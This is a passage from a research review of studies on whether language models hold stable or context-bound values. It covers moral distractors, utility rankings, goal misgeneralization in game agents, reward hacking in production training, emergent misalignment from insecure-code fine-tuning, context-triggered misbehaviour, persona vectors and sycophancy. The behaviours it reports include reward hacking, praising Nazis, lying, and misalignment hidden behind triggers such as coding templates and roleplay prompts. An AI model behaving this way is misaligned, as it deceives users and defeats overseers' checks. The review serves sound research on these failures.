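Zhang and colleagues conclude that advanced models have a compact and stable core of values, but their main table doesn't fit this well. Claude Opus 4.6 (0.480) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.453), among the most advanced models in the table, have the widest spreads of answers, while GPT-4.1-mini has a spread of only 0.065. The listed figures average about 0.19 for the closed models and 0.11 for the open ones, most of which are small. A wide spread need not mean unstable values, though, because a more capable model may be better at answering as the person in the description.

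A described hardship can also change how difficult it would be to act on a value. Someone short of money may rate pleasure lower because it has become harder to afford, while still caring about it as much as before. The survey in which adolescents rated their values separately for home and school is similar and has the same weakness.

### Irrelevant stories before a moral question

A change in a model's answer is harder to justify when the added detail is irrelevant. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, took their design from situationism, particularly its experiments on smells, noise and helping. They collected 30 short texts and 30 images from databases in which people had rated each item's emotional tone. Each set had ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant items. One pleasant text describes a quiet Saturday breakfast,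 a neutral one describes untangling hair after a party, and an unpleasant one describes a foul-smelling drunk man grabbing your sleeve.

The researchers removed stories, such as the death of a relative, that might reasonably excuse someone from their usual duties. They also put the word "Later" between the story and the moral question to separate the two in time.

The main test used a set of short scenarios with two possible actions. In 687 of them the right action is obvious, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run driver instead of ignoring them. Another 680 are real dilemmas, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide. The analysis kept the scenarios in which one action follows a common moral rule and the other breaks it. The model could answer only A or B, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each. They then calculated

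*p*(rule-following) / (*p*(rule-following) + *p*(rule-breaking))

For example, if a model gives probability 0.60 to the action that keeps a promise, 0.20 to the one that breaks it and the rest to other output, the result is 0.60/0.80, or 75 per cent. They asked every question with the options in both orders and averaged the two results, which would largely cancel out any bias towards the first option. The table gives the averages for the clear-cut scenarios.

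| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Shaw and colleagues report that distractors can shift moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, a figure that comes from the Llama model. In the table, its score falls by 29.7 percentage points with an unpleasant story and by 20.5 points with a neutral one, so about two-thirds of the drop is unrelated to emotional tone. The drop seems to come mainly from putting any story before the question, perhaps because the model is small and fails to identify what it has to answer.

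The best evidence for an effect of tone comes from Qwen3. A neutral story didn't lower its score, and an unpleasant one lowered it by 12.7 points compared with a neutral one. For GPT-4.1, the same comparison gives a small difference of 0.9 points, which is statistically significant because there were so many questions. In the real dilemmas, no kind of story significantly changed GPT-4.1's score compared with having no story.

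The measure averages probabilities, so it can fall without any change in the model's choices. Qwen3's fall from 98.8 to 86.1 per cent could mean that it switched to the wrong action in about one scenario in eight. It could also mean that it became slightly less sure of the right action in every scenario, in which case a system that always takes the more probable action would behave as before.

In two further tests, models judged other people. In the first, they rated 500 everyday actions as good, acceptable or wrong. The probability that Qwen3 gave to "wrong" rose from 12 to 33 per cent with an unpleasant story and to 17 per cent with a neutral one. GPT-4.1's rose from 29 to 33 per cent with an unpleasant story and to 35 per cent with a neutral one, so unpleasantness can't explain its shift.

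The second used 250 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Shaw and colleagues emphasise that unpleasant stories made models more likely to blame everyone involved. For Qwen3, that verdict rose from 3 to 6 per cent. But the probability of blaming only the post's writer fell from 49 to 12 per cent, and even a neutral story lowered it to 22 per cent. Qwen3 therefore became much more lenient towards the writer after an unpleasant story, which doesn't fit the idea that such stories make a model harsher. None of the stories significantly changed GPT-4.1's verdicts compared with no story.

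Images had much weaker effects. The researchers tried them on two small models, and the largest shift in the average score, about two percentage points, came from neutral images.

Telling models to ignore irrelevant context had mixed results. The instruction reduced the score gap between unpleasant and neutral stories from 12.7 points to 2.8 for Qwen3, but slightly increased it for Gemma. Reasoning before answering helped more. On a smaller set of 50 scenarios, unpleasant stories lowered Qwen3's score by 11.3 points compared with neutral ones when the model answered immediately, and by 1.2 points when it reasoned first.

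The reasoning also gives a clue about why the stories affect the answers. In one example, Qwen3 wrote that an earlier unpleasant experience with a roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, which could influence the decision. It was predicting what a person in the story would do, and the set-up invites this because the stories address the reader as "you" and models are then asked what "you" would do. The model only reads about an experience, unlike a shopper outside a bakery who really smells the cinnamon. A closer human equivalent would be to ask people to imagine a bad morning and then say how they would act.

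Shaw and colleagues think their findings challenge the assumption that language models have stable values. For the three small models, the results show that a questionnaire score from a clean prompt poorly predicts the answers in a cluttered one. The evidence about large models is much weaker. GPT-4.1 was the only large model tested, its answers barely changed in the clear-cut cases, and developers have since released far more capable systems, many of which reason before they answer. To find out how those systems behave, someone would have to run the experiment on them, preferably with stories about a third person and free-form answers instead of A or B.

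### Coherent rankings and unstable answers

Two other studies seem to contradict each other about whether models have values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, concluded that models do have values, and that larger models have more coherent ones. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

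If a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, its preferences form a cycle, and the three outcomes have no consistent ranking. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are cyclic. The rate was below 1 per cent in the largest models.

Mazeika and colleagues then gave each outcome a *utility*, a number for how much the model prefers it. To allow for inconsistent answers, they let each utility vary randomly around an average *μ* with variance *σ*². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

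*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability, so that Φ(0) is one half. The better this formula fits a model's choices, the more its preferences behave like a single ranking. Some of the rankings were disturbing, including cases in which a model placed AI systems above people.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) concluded that much of what such surveys find comes from their design. They gave five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries.

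When a question has four possible answers, one step on that scale is 0.33, so 0.114 is about a third of a step. That is a modest change on an average question, but it is enough to make a model seem to share the opinions of a different country. The comparison would be more informative if it included people's reactions to the same changes, since format also affects how people answer surveys.

Both results can be true, partly because the first study averages out much of the variation that the second one measures. Suppose a model chooses *x* over *y* 90 per cent of the time when *x* is listed first and 40 per cent of the time when it is listed second. A survey that uses only one order will find either a strong preference for *x* or a mild preference for *y*, depending on the order. Pooling both orders gives 65 per cent for *x*. If the model favours the first option to a similar degree in every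 pair, the pooled answers can form a perfectly consistent ranking even though many single answers depend on the order of the options.

Whether a change of format reverses a preference also depends on how far apart the average utilities of the two outcomes are. Let both variances in the formula be 1, and suppose the change adds 0.5 to the utility of whichever outcome the model likes less. If the averages started 2 apart, the probability of choosing the preferred outcome falls from 92 to 86 per cent, and the ranking stays the same. If they started 0.2 apart, the probability falls from 56 to 42 per cent, and the ranking reverses. A model may therefore consistently rank outcomes as different as a parrot and a change in property law, while its answers on finely balanced opinions depend on the format of the question.

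Forced choices make even the slightest leaning look like a preference. A model that has to choose between saving ten lives in the United States and ten in Nigeria can't answer that the two are equally good. In a case study, Khan and colleagues report that broad findings from *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent. This is a serious objection to treating a forced ranking of nationalities as evidence of what the model cares about. It is a weaker objection to the low rate of cycles, because a model with no leanings would have produced many more.

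Neither study tests whether values depend on context. A model could rank honesty above profit and profit above speed when it works in a shop, and reverse the order when it keeps the accounts. Its preferences would have no cycles in either setting, and a separate utility function would fit each set of choices very well. Mazeika and colleagues asked their questions in essentially one setting, so a model with a fixed ranking there could still have a different ranking elsewhere.

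### What a changed answer can show

When a model's answer changes with its context, the model may have a context-bound value. It may instead be so sensitive to wording that any rephrasing would have had a similar effect. Or it may be playing a role that the context suggested. The table lists what each test changes, its closest equivalent in research on people, and whether it holds consequences constant, as a test of context-bound values must.

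| Study | What changes | Closest human measure | Are consequences constant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Questionnaire or task | Personality coefficient | No, each task has its own |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Whether earlier questions are in view | Temporal stability, and the link between intention and behaviour | Yes, within a task |
| Yu and colleagues | Described place or life event | Average self-reports in different situations | No, and the model makes no choice |
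| Zhang and colleagues | Described social and economic conditions | Ratings of values in different settings | No, hardship can change costs |
| Shaw and colleagues | Irrelevant story or image | Experiments on smells and found coins | Yes, as described to the model |
| Mazeika and colleagues | The pair of outcomes | Consistency of a person's choices | Not applicable, since the outcomes are what the model compares |
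| Khan and colleagues | Order and form of the answers | Reliability of a questionnaire | Yes |

The study of cheating schoolchildren compared the same individuals' ranks across different kinds of temptation, and none of these tests makes an equivalent comparison. When they change the situation in a meaningful way, the consequences change too. The tests that hold consequences constant mostly change something superficial.

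Researchers could rule out general sensitivity to wording as the cause of a difference between contexts by testing many wordings in each. Suppose a model is honest in 80 per cent of customer-service conversations and 60 per cent of accounting ones, and that its honesty rate varies between wordings within each context with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With one wording per context, differences in wording alone would produce a typical gap of 15 × √2, or about 21 points, so a 20-point gap would be weak evidence that context matters. With 20 wordings per context, the typical gap from wording alone falls to 15 × √(2/20), or about 5 points, so a 20-point gap would be strong evidence. Researchers would also need to run each wording enough times to measure its honesty rate reliably.

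It is harder to tell whether a model is playing a role or has a value that depends on context. One approach is to give the model the same unpleasant story in two ways, each followed by an unrelated moral question. In one version the story happens to "you", and in the other the user pastes it in as a document to proofread. If only the first version changes the model's answer, the model was probably answering as the character in the story. Shaw and colleagues did not make this comparison.

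If an accounting prompt leads a model to act like a crooked bookkeeper, the false accounts do the same damage whether the cause is a role or a value. The cause does affect how a developer can fix the problem. Rewriting the prompt or telling the model to answer as itself can often remove a role, but a value that reinforcement has tied to accounting should persist through both.

The penalty test described earlier for people would also work on models. An experimenter could tell a model, both in customer service and in accounting, that an honest report will cost its employer £100, then £1,000, then £10,000, while keeping the chance of detection and the harm to others equal. If the model stopped reporting honestly at a lower amount in accounting, and also at a shorter delay when the penalty was a delay instead of lost money, honesty would seem to have less weight in accounting. The test would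 not show that reinforcement caused the difference, because experimenters can't learn what the model was rewarded for in training by varying its prompt.

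## Training experiments and measurements inside the network

To find out whether reinforcement makes values context-bound, researchers have to train a system with chosen rewards in chosen contexts, then test it in other contexts. They began with small neural networks that play video games.

### Coins

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, but the levels varied in other ways, so the agents learned to cope with unfamiliar obstacles. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps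 its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what its developers rewarded.

Counting the coins an agent collects can hide the failure, because the agent bumps into many of them on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later experiment with the same game, a trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava.

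These agents had the same wrong goal in every level, running to the right, rather than values that depended on context. The coin and the right-hand end had always appeared together, so the rewards couldn't distinguish them. Under the simple model of reinforcement described earlier, a reward strengthens every active input equally, so the agents should have been drawn to both. Real learners favour some features over others. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

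When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agents became much better at seeking it. Rohin Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spread the coins over only the last fifth of each level, and the agents then sought them anywhere. These results support the expectation that varied rewards produce broader goals, even when the variety doesn't cover every setting used in the test. Mazes required more variety. An agent that looked for cheese kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the region where it appeared in training was quite large.

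### Cheese

Turner's group examined one of Langosco's maze networks in detail in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). The network has 3.5 million adjustable numbers and moves a mouse through a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, but in the tests it could be anywhere.

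Training did not give this network a single goal. In about 5,000 test mazes where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner split, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time, so always predicting the cheese would be right that often. Mini and colleagues predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 per cent of the mazes, avoiding nearly two-fifths of the errors, by using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the fork to the cheese both in steps and in a straight line.

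Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped to predict the mouse's choice even after they allowed for the number of steps. This suggests that the mouse wanted cheese more when it saw some nearby, as shard theory predicts. The effect of the number of steps isn't evidence of context-dependent values, because a mouse that wanted cheese equally everywhere might still skip a distant piece to avoid the longer walk. Straight-line distance doesn't measure the length of the walk, since cheese just behind a wall can take many steps to reach.

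It is also their least secure result. The two distances tend to rise and fall together, which makes their effects hard to separate, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs the group could leave out the straight-line distance without losing accuracy. Fixed goals might also explain why cheese near the corner was more attractive, if the mouse gained something from being close to the corner as well as from the cheese.

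Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network. Halfway through, it has 128 grids of numbers, and 11 of them tracked the location of the cheese. When the researchers replaced those 11 grids with ones from a maze that had its cheese elsewhere, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of mazes. When the replacements came from a maze with its cheese in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 grids often drew the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. These interventions show that the grids help to cause the behaviour. No study of people's values has been able to show a cause so directly. However, the interventions don't show that cheese stops influencing the mouse in some contexts.

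*Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a study on the Alignment Forum, tested that on the same network. The experimenter removed all the walls and compared the mouse's preferred moves with and without cheese. Adding cheese changed the moves near it but had little effect further away. The network might have failed to detect distant cheese, so the experimenter trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal numbers. Probes on most layers identified almost perfectly whether the maze contained cheese, wherever the mouse stood. At the last stage, which selects the move, they were still right about 90 per cent of the time.

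This looks like the difference between failing to notice something and noticing it without caring. But a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. And in a maze without walls, cheese that looks far away is also far to walk to, so a mouse that always likes cheese and dislikes long walks would behave in much the same way. The study also covers only one network, in mazes unlike any it had trained in.

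### Reward hacking in production training

The best evidence on language models trained with reinforcement learning comes from a November 2025 paper by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for instance by writing a program that passes its tests without doing what it was meant to do. Their models learned to reward hack in a realistic version of Anthropic's own training, and then misbehaved in other ways.

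MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models safety training, using reinforcement learning from human feedback on prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that this training reduced misbehaviour to zero in chat-like tests. In agentic tests, where a model carries out a task instead of answering a question, up to 70 per cent of the earlier misbehaviour remained.

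This result fits the prediction that reinforcement ties values to contexts. Both stages of training used rewards, and the experimenters knew what kind of prompt the safety training had covered. But 70 per cent is the highest figure among several tests, and an agentic task differs from a chat in what a model can gain by misbehaving, since a chat often has no score to exploit. A model with the same bad values everywhere might misbehave only where it gains something by it, so the result would be stronger evidence if the model could have gained as much in the chats as in the agentic tasks.

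The first stage of the experiment also suggests the opposite, because rewards for exploiting flawed scoring led to misbehaviour well beyond the tasks in which the model earned them.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues had already found something similar with a simpler method. In 2025, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as "How do I make a quick buck?". It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

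About 20 per cent of its answers to such questions were misaligned. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, one of the open models tested. Control models trained on secure code showed no broad effect. Neither did those trained on the same insecure code when the users in the training examples asked for it for teaching purposes. The change therefore depended on whether the request gave an innocent reason for the insecure code, and not on the code alone.

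A model trained to write bad code also gave bad medical advice, so the effect of training spread well beyond contexts like those it covered. The effect was still much stronger in contexts that resembled the training. When Betley and colleagues reworded their questions to evoke coding, the share of misaligned answers rose from 20 to 65 per cent.

Betley's experiments also used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate the answers it is given, so the results are evidence about how learned behaviour spreads, and only indirectly about the effects of rewards.

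### One account of both results

The simple model of reinforcement can produce both patterns. Suppose reward hacking in agentic tasks adds 1 to an input found in every setting and 1 to an input found only in agentic tasks. Developers then train the AI system in chat, subtracting equally from the common input and from an input found only in chat, until the system no longer misbehaves there.

| | Common input | Agentic input | Chat input | Inclination to misbehave in agentic tasks | Inclination to misbehave in chat |
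|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After reward hacking | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| After safety training in chat | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The misbehaviour first spreads from agentic tasks to chat. Safety training then removes it in chat but leaves three-quarters of it in agentic tasks. This figure is close to MacDiarmid's 70 per cent only by coincidence, because it depends on how many inputs the settings share. But some misbehaviour will remain in agentic tasks whatever the numbers are, since training in chat never involves the agentic input and has nothing left to correct once the chats look good. The same learning rule explains why the effects of the first training spread to chat and why those of safety training seemed not to spread to agentic tasks.

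Dubiński and colleagues propose much the same explanation in words. They think fine-tuning changes a model's general tendencies and also teaches it tendencies tied to features of the training data, and that common remedies mostly remove the general changes. They tested this by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful chat in the training data. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as Python text. GPT-4o's answers were now misaligned 22.3 per cent of the time when 20 per cent of the training examples were insecure code, and 25.0 per cent of the time when 90 per cent were. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 31.2 and 43.3 per cent.

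This comes close to the test that most prompt-only studies lacked, because the question and its stakes stay the same, the format gives no reason to answer differently, and the researchers know what the model learned from. When the format did set off misbehaviour, the misbehaviour extended to topics unrelated to code.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on good and bad examples that differed only in subject. The examples were recipes, of which 10 to 30 per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. A GPT-4o model trained with 20 per cent poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Like Jenkins and Harrison's pigeons, the model learned which contexts mattered from a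 contrast in its training.

One result fits the simple model badly. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of helpful chat. Afterwards, only 0.41 per cent of its answers with the coding template (about ten in 2,400) were misaligned. By the reasoning in the table, much more misalignment should have survived. Chat training evidently can repair behaviour outside ordinary chat. It may have done so here because a chat question in a coding template is still much more like chat than a real agentic task is. Nobody has tested whether that explains the difference from MacDiarmid's result.

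### How far narrow training spreads

Shard theory has no measure of how similar two contexts are, but Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer one in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They ran the harmful training examples through a model before fine-tuning it and recorded its *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations to find the centre of the training data, then measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from that centre. GPT-5.4 then rated how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were.

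Models gave more evil answers to questions that were closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data. Before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07, so the closer questions weren't simply the ones that invite bad answers.

The figure makes the answers look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance, put them in groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages, which removes much of the noise, just as averaging over many situations did for human traits. If the correlation for single questions is *r*, and the questions in each group are about equally distant, the correlation for groups of 20 is about

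*r* / √(*r*² + (1 − *r*²)/20)

A group correlation of −0.73 then implies a correlation of only about −0.23 for single questions, so distance predicts which kinds of question will go wrong much better than it predicts whether a particular answer will.

The format of the training data also had a large effect on how often models gave misaligned answers. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Training on the code version typically produced fewer misaligned answers, with an average drop of 52.5 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model learns a general lesson such as "be harmful" from the content alone.

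Some effects of context look more like general sensitivity to wording. Li and colleagues added random fragments of text to the end of the same eight questions. The average evilness score then varied between versions by 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. Some extremes are expected with 200 versions of each question, but the result is a reason not to treat every difference between responses to two prompts as a difference in values.

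Developers also try to limit the spread of bad behaviour through *inoculation prompting*. During training, they add an instruction that makes the behaviour seem expected, then remove it afterwards. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this reduced the misbehaviour that followed reward hacking by 75 to 90 per cent.

But the instruction itself can become a cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Models trained this way without an inoculation prompt called themselves Hitler in 31 per cent of tests that used the same answer format. When training included the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most models almost never called themselves Hitler in tests without the prompt, but did so in nearly all of their answers when the test included it. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected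 characters" often triggered the behaviour, so it depended partly on shared words rather than on the instruction's meaning.

The effect was weaker in GPT-4.1 when training was more like reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment with false answers to trivia questions, Dubiński and colleagues trained the model either on its own answers or on another model's. When they later repeated the inoculation prompt, 11.6 per cent of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned in the version trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6 per cent in the other version. Training Qwen3-32B on its own answers made no such difference. These experiments used no rewards, so they can't show how large the effect would be in full reinforcement learning.

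### Training for a consistent character

If training changes both general and local tendencies, developers might strengthen the general ones by rewarding the same character in many contexts. The helpful chat examples in Dubiński's experiments were a small version of this. Models trained on them behaved well in ordinary conversation even when most of the other examples were harmful, but often still behaved badly when a question looked like code.

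Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to express the high or low end of each Big Five trait, such as extraversion, and asked it questions on 30 topics. Another model scored the answers out of 10 for each trait. Fine-tuning made the traits stronger and more consistent across topics than simply instructing the model to show them. The fine-tuned models averaged 9.27 with a variance of 0.78, compared with 8.70 and 1.18 for the instruction.

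This test is much easier than the one developers face. A model loses nothing by sounding outgoing about both cooking and travel, but honesty matters most where a lie would help it complete a task. Scores this close to the maximum also leave little room to detect differences between topics. To test a trained character properly, researchers would need to reward honesty in some kinds of task, leave other kinds out of the training, and then offer the same advantage for lying in both.

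### Finding a trait inside the network

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers whether the same internal mechanism is active in two contexts, so they have begun to look for traits in the model's activations, usually by comparing two average activations. Li and colleagues describe how Runjin Chen and colleagues used this method in their 2025 research on what they called *persona vectors*.

1. Put an instruction to be evil before a set of requests, and record the average activations.
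2. Put an instruction to be kind before requests, and record the average again.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction that points from kind to evil.

In an invented network with only two activations, the averages might be (5, 2) for evil answers and (1, 2) for kind ones. The difference is (4, 0), so only the first number matters. A new answer with activations of (4, 7) counts as leaning towards evil because 4 is nearer to 5 than to 1. Researchers can also add the direction to the activations while the model writes, which is called *steering*, to see whether its answers become more evil.

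Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning moved models along such directions, and that this could account for emergent misalignment. On this view, learning to write insecure code makes a model's character worse in general. Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that models trained on different harmful data all moved in much the same direction.

Li and colleagues dispute that there is one common direction. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the Olmo model, the directions produced by training on bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30 per cent, while removing the insecure-code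 direction raised it to 15.28 per cent. So some harmful datasets change a model in a shared way, but others seem to produce similar misbehaviour through different internal changes.

Their further claim, that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from adopting an evil persona, is less well supported. They told four models to be evil and found that distance from the training data no longer predicted how evil the answers were, with an average correlation of −0.08. But that average includes −0.66 for Olmo and +0.69 for another model, and Olmo's correlation was almost the same when it was fine-tuned instead of told to be evil.

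### Whether the state changes or only its expression

A direction found by comparing an evil instruction with a kind one may partly reflect the wording of the instructions. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, tried to avoid this by keeping the situation fixed. For each Big Five trait, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions, each pair showing a high-trait and a low-trait reaction to the same situation. They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features that were active in many more of the high-trait reactions than the low-trait ones, or the reverse. Finally, they steered an eight-billion-parameter model with each candidate feature and kept those that changed its answers as intended.

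The conscientiousness feature was active in 347 of the 500 high reactions and 31 of the low ones. After Zhang and colleagues reworded every reaction, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature responds to more than vocabulary. The agreeableness feature was active in 202 of the high reactions and 45 of the low ones. If it represents agreeableness, it misses most of the agreeable reactions. In a separate set of situations, steering with the selected features moved the model's choices in both directions. Steering also changed how the model handled social tasks.

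The model has internal features that can push its behaviour towards a trait in many settings. This doesn't show that the model would have the same level of the trait in each setting without intervention, because the researchers set the level themselves. Similarly, a drug that makes people more talkative at parties and at work doesn't show that they are normally equally talkative in both places.

Wei and colleagues looked for differences between situations instead. They told two models to show a trait or its opposite, and picked out the neurons whose activity differed by more than ten percentage points between the two instructions. They repeated this for each of 30 topics, and the pattern of these neurons varied a great deal from topic to topic. The largest distance between two topics within one trait was about as large as the distance between different traits. Questions on the same topic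 produced similar patterns. They compare this to the stable if-then profiles that Mischel and Shoda found in people.

The comparison favors finding a large difference between topics, because thirty topics make 435 pairs and the largest distance among them will be big even if most are small. The patterns also include how active each neuron was, which could reflect what a text is about as well as the trait it expresses. To show that questions on one topic cluster together, Wei and colleagues used a method that looks for the axes along which known groups differ most, which makes clusters easier to find. The study is good evidence that situations change activity in these neurons, but weak evidence that they change the model's personality.

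"Internal state" can mean either the connections in a network or the activity in them. In a trained network, as in Mischel and Shoda's theory of people, the connections stay fixed across situations while the activity changes. A model's activations can therefore change while its values stay constant. A value would be context-bound if the same consideration, equally active inside the model, influenced its choice less in one context than in another with the same stakes.

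Researchers could test this for honesty with the methods above, first using a probe to check whether a model represents a statement as false as clearly in accounting as in customer service. If it doesn't, the model may be failing to detect the lie. If it does, they could strengthen or weaken that representation by the same amount in both contexts and compare how much the model's choices change. The maze study found that the network represented the cheese at any distance, but that the cheese affected its moves only when nearby. This is only part of the evidence needed, because distant cheese also took more steps to reach.

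## Records of AI systems in use

Training experiments compare a few contexts that researchers have chosen. In ordinary use, the same model may help one person write a prayer and another plan a database, so developers' records cover a far wider range of contexts than any test. But nobody holds other factors constant in ordinary use, so when a model behaves differently in two recorded conversations, the users, requests and stakes usually differ as well.

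### Thousands of values in ordinary conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by their employer, Anthropic. They took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, 91 per cent of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller Claude model then sorted the conversations by how much judgment they called for, from questions that call for none, such as "What's the capital of France?", to questions with no answer that is right for everyone, such as "Should I become a vegetarian?" The researchers kept the 308,210 conversations (44 per cent) that depended mainly on judgment.

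Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the values in these conversations, using labels of one to four words. A value could be any consideration about what is good or desirable that seemed to guide the response, so clarity counted as well as honesty. The model found 3,307 different values in Claude's responses, with about four mentions per conversation. For users, it listed only values they stated outright, and found 2,483.

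The most common labels for Claude were helpfulness (23.4 per cent of conversations), professionalism (22.9), transparency (17.4), clarity (16.6) and thoroughness (14.3). Three-quarters of the labels each appeared in fewer than 0.04 per cent of conversations (about 120).

Huang and colleagues report that the common values also varied least between contexts. They divided the standard deviation of each value's frequency across tasks by its average frequency. This ratio was lowest for transparency (1.23), helpfulness (1.30) and thoroughness (1.42). Even these values varied a lot, since the standard deviation was larger than the average.

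Rare values would look more dependent on context than common ones even if they weren't. Suppose a value appears in 0.04 per cent of conversations whatever the task, and the conversations are spread evenly over the 458 kinds of task at the middle level of the study's classification. Each kind of task then has about 673 conversations, and the value appears 0.27 times in them on average. Chance alone would give a ratio of about 1/√0.27, or 1.9, well above the figure for transparency.

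Other values were clearly associated with a task or with something the user had expressed.

| Context | Values unusually common in Claude's responses |
|---|---|
| Relationship advice | Healthy boundaries, mutual respect |
| Controversial historical events | Historical accuracy |
| Ethics of technology | Human agency |
| User values authenticity | Authenticity |
| User values competence | Accountability, humility |
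| User values deception | Ethical integrity, harm prevention, honesty |

These associations are too strong to be chance, but in a sample this large even a small difference can be statistically significant. For example, a value found in 5 per cent of all conversations would be significantly more common in one task if it appeared in about 6.3 per cent of 5,000 conversations on that task.

### Whose value it is

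When a user asks for a prayer, religious devotion shapes the response, so it counts as a value under the study's definition. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is not clear Claude holds this value. They also tried their method on a public conversation in which someone asked a chatbot to shorten the names of products such as plastic chillies. The labelling model listed efficiency and clarity as the chatbot's values, although the chatbot had only done what the user asked. When instructed to list only values the chatbot stated outright, the labelling model listed none.

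Huang and colleagues instructed the labelling model to look for places where the AI helps users achieve their values, which makes some overlap between Claude's values and its users' values inevitable. When Claude was supportive and the user had expressed a value, the two shared a label 20.1 per cent of the time. The figure was 15.3 per cent when Claude reframed the user's concerns and 1.2 per cent when it strongly resisted them. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this mirroring is a suitable response to users or sycophancy.

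A model may also express a value only when a request calls for it. Suppose 10 per cent of marketing requests and 0.5 per cent of gardening requests ask for a false claim, and a model objects every time. Honesty will appear 20 times as often in marketing, though the model is equally honest in both. Researchers who asked people which values their current activity expressed had the same problem.

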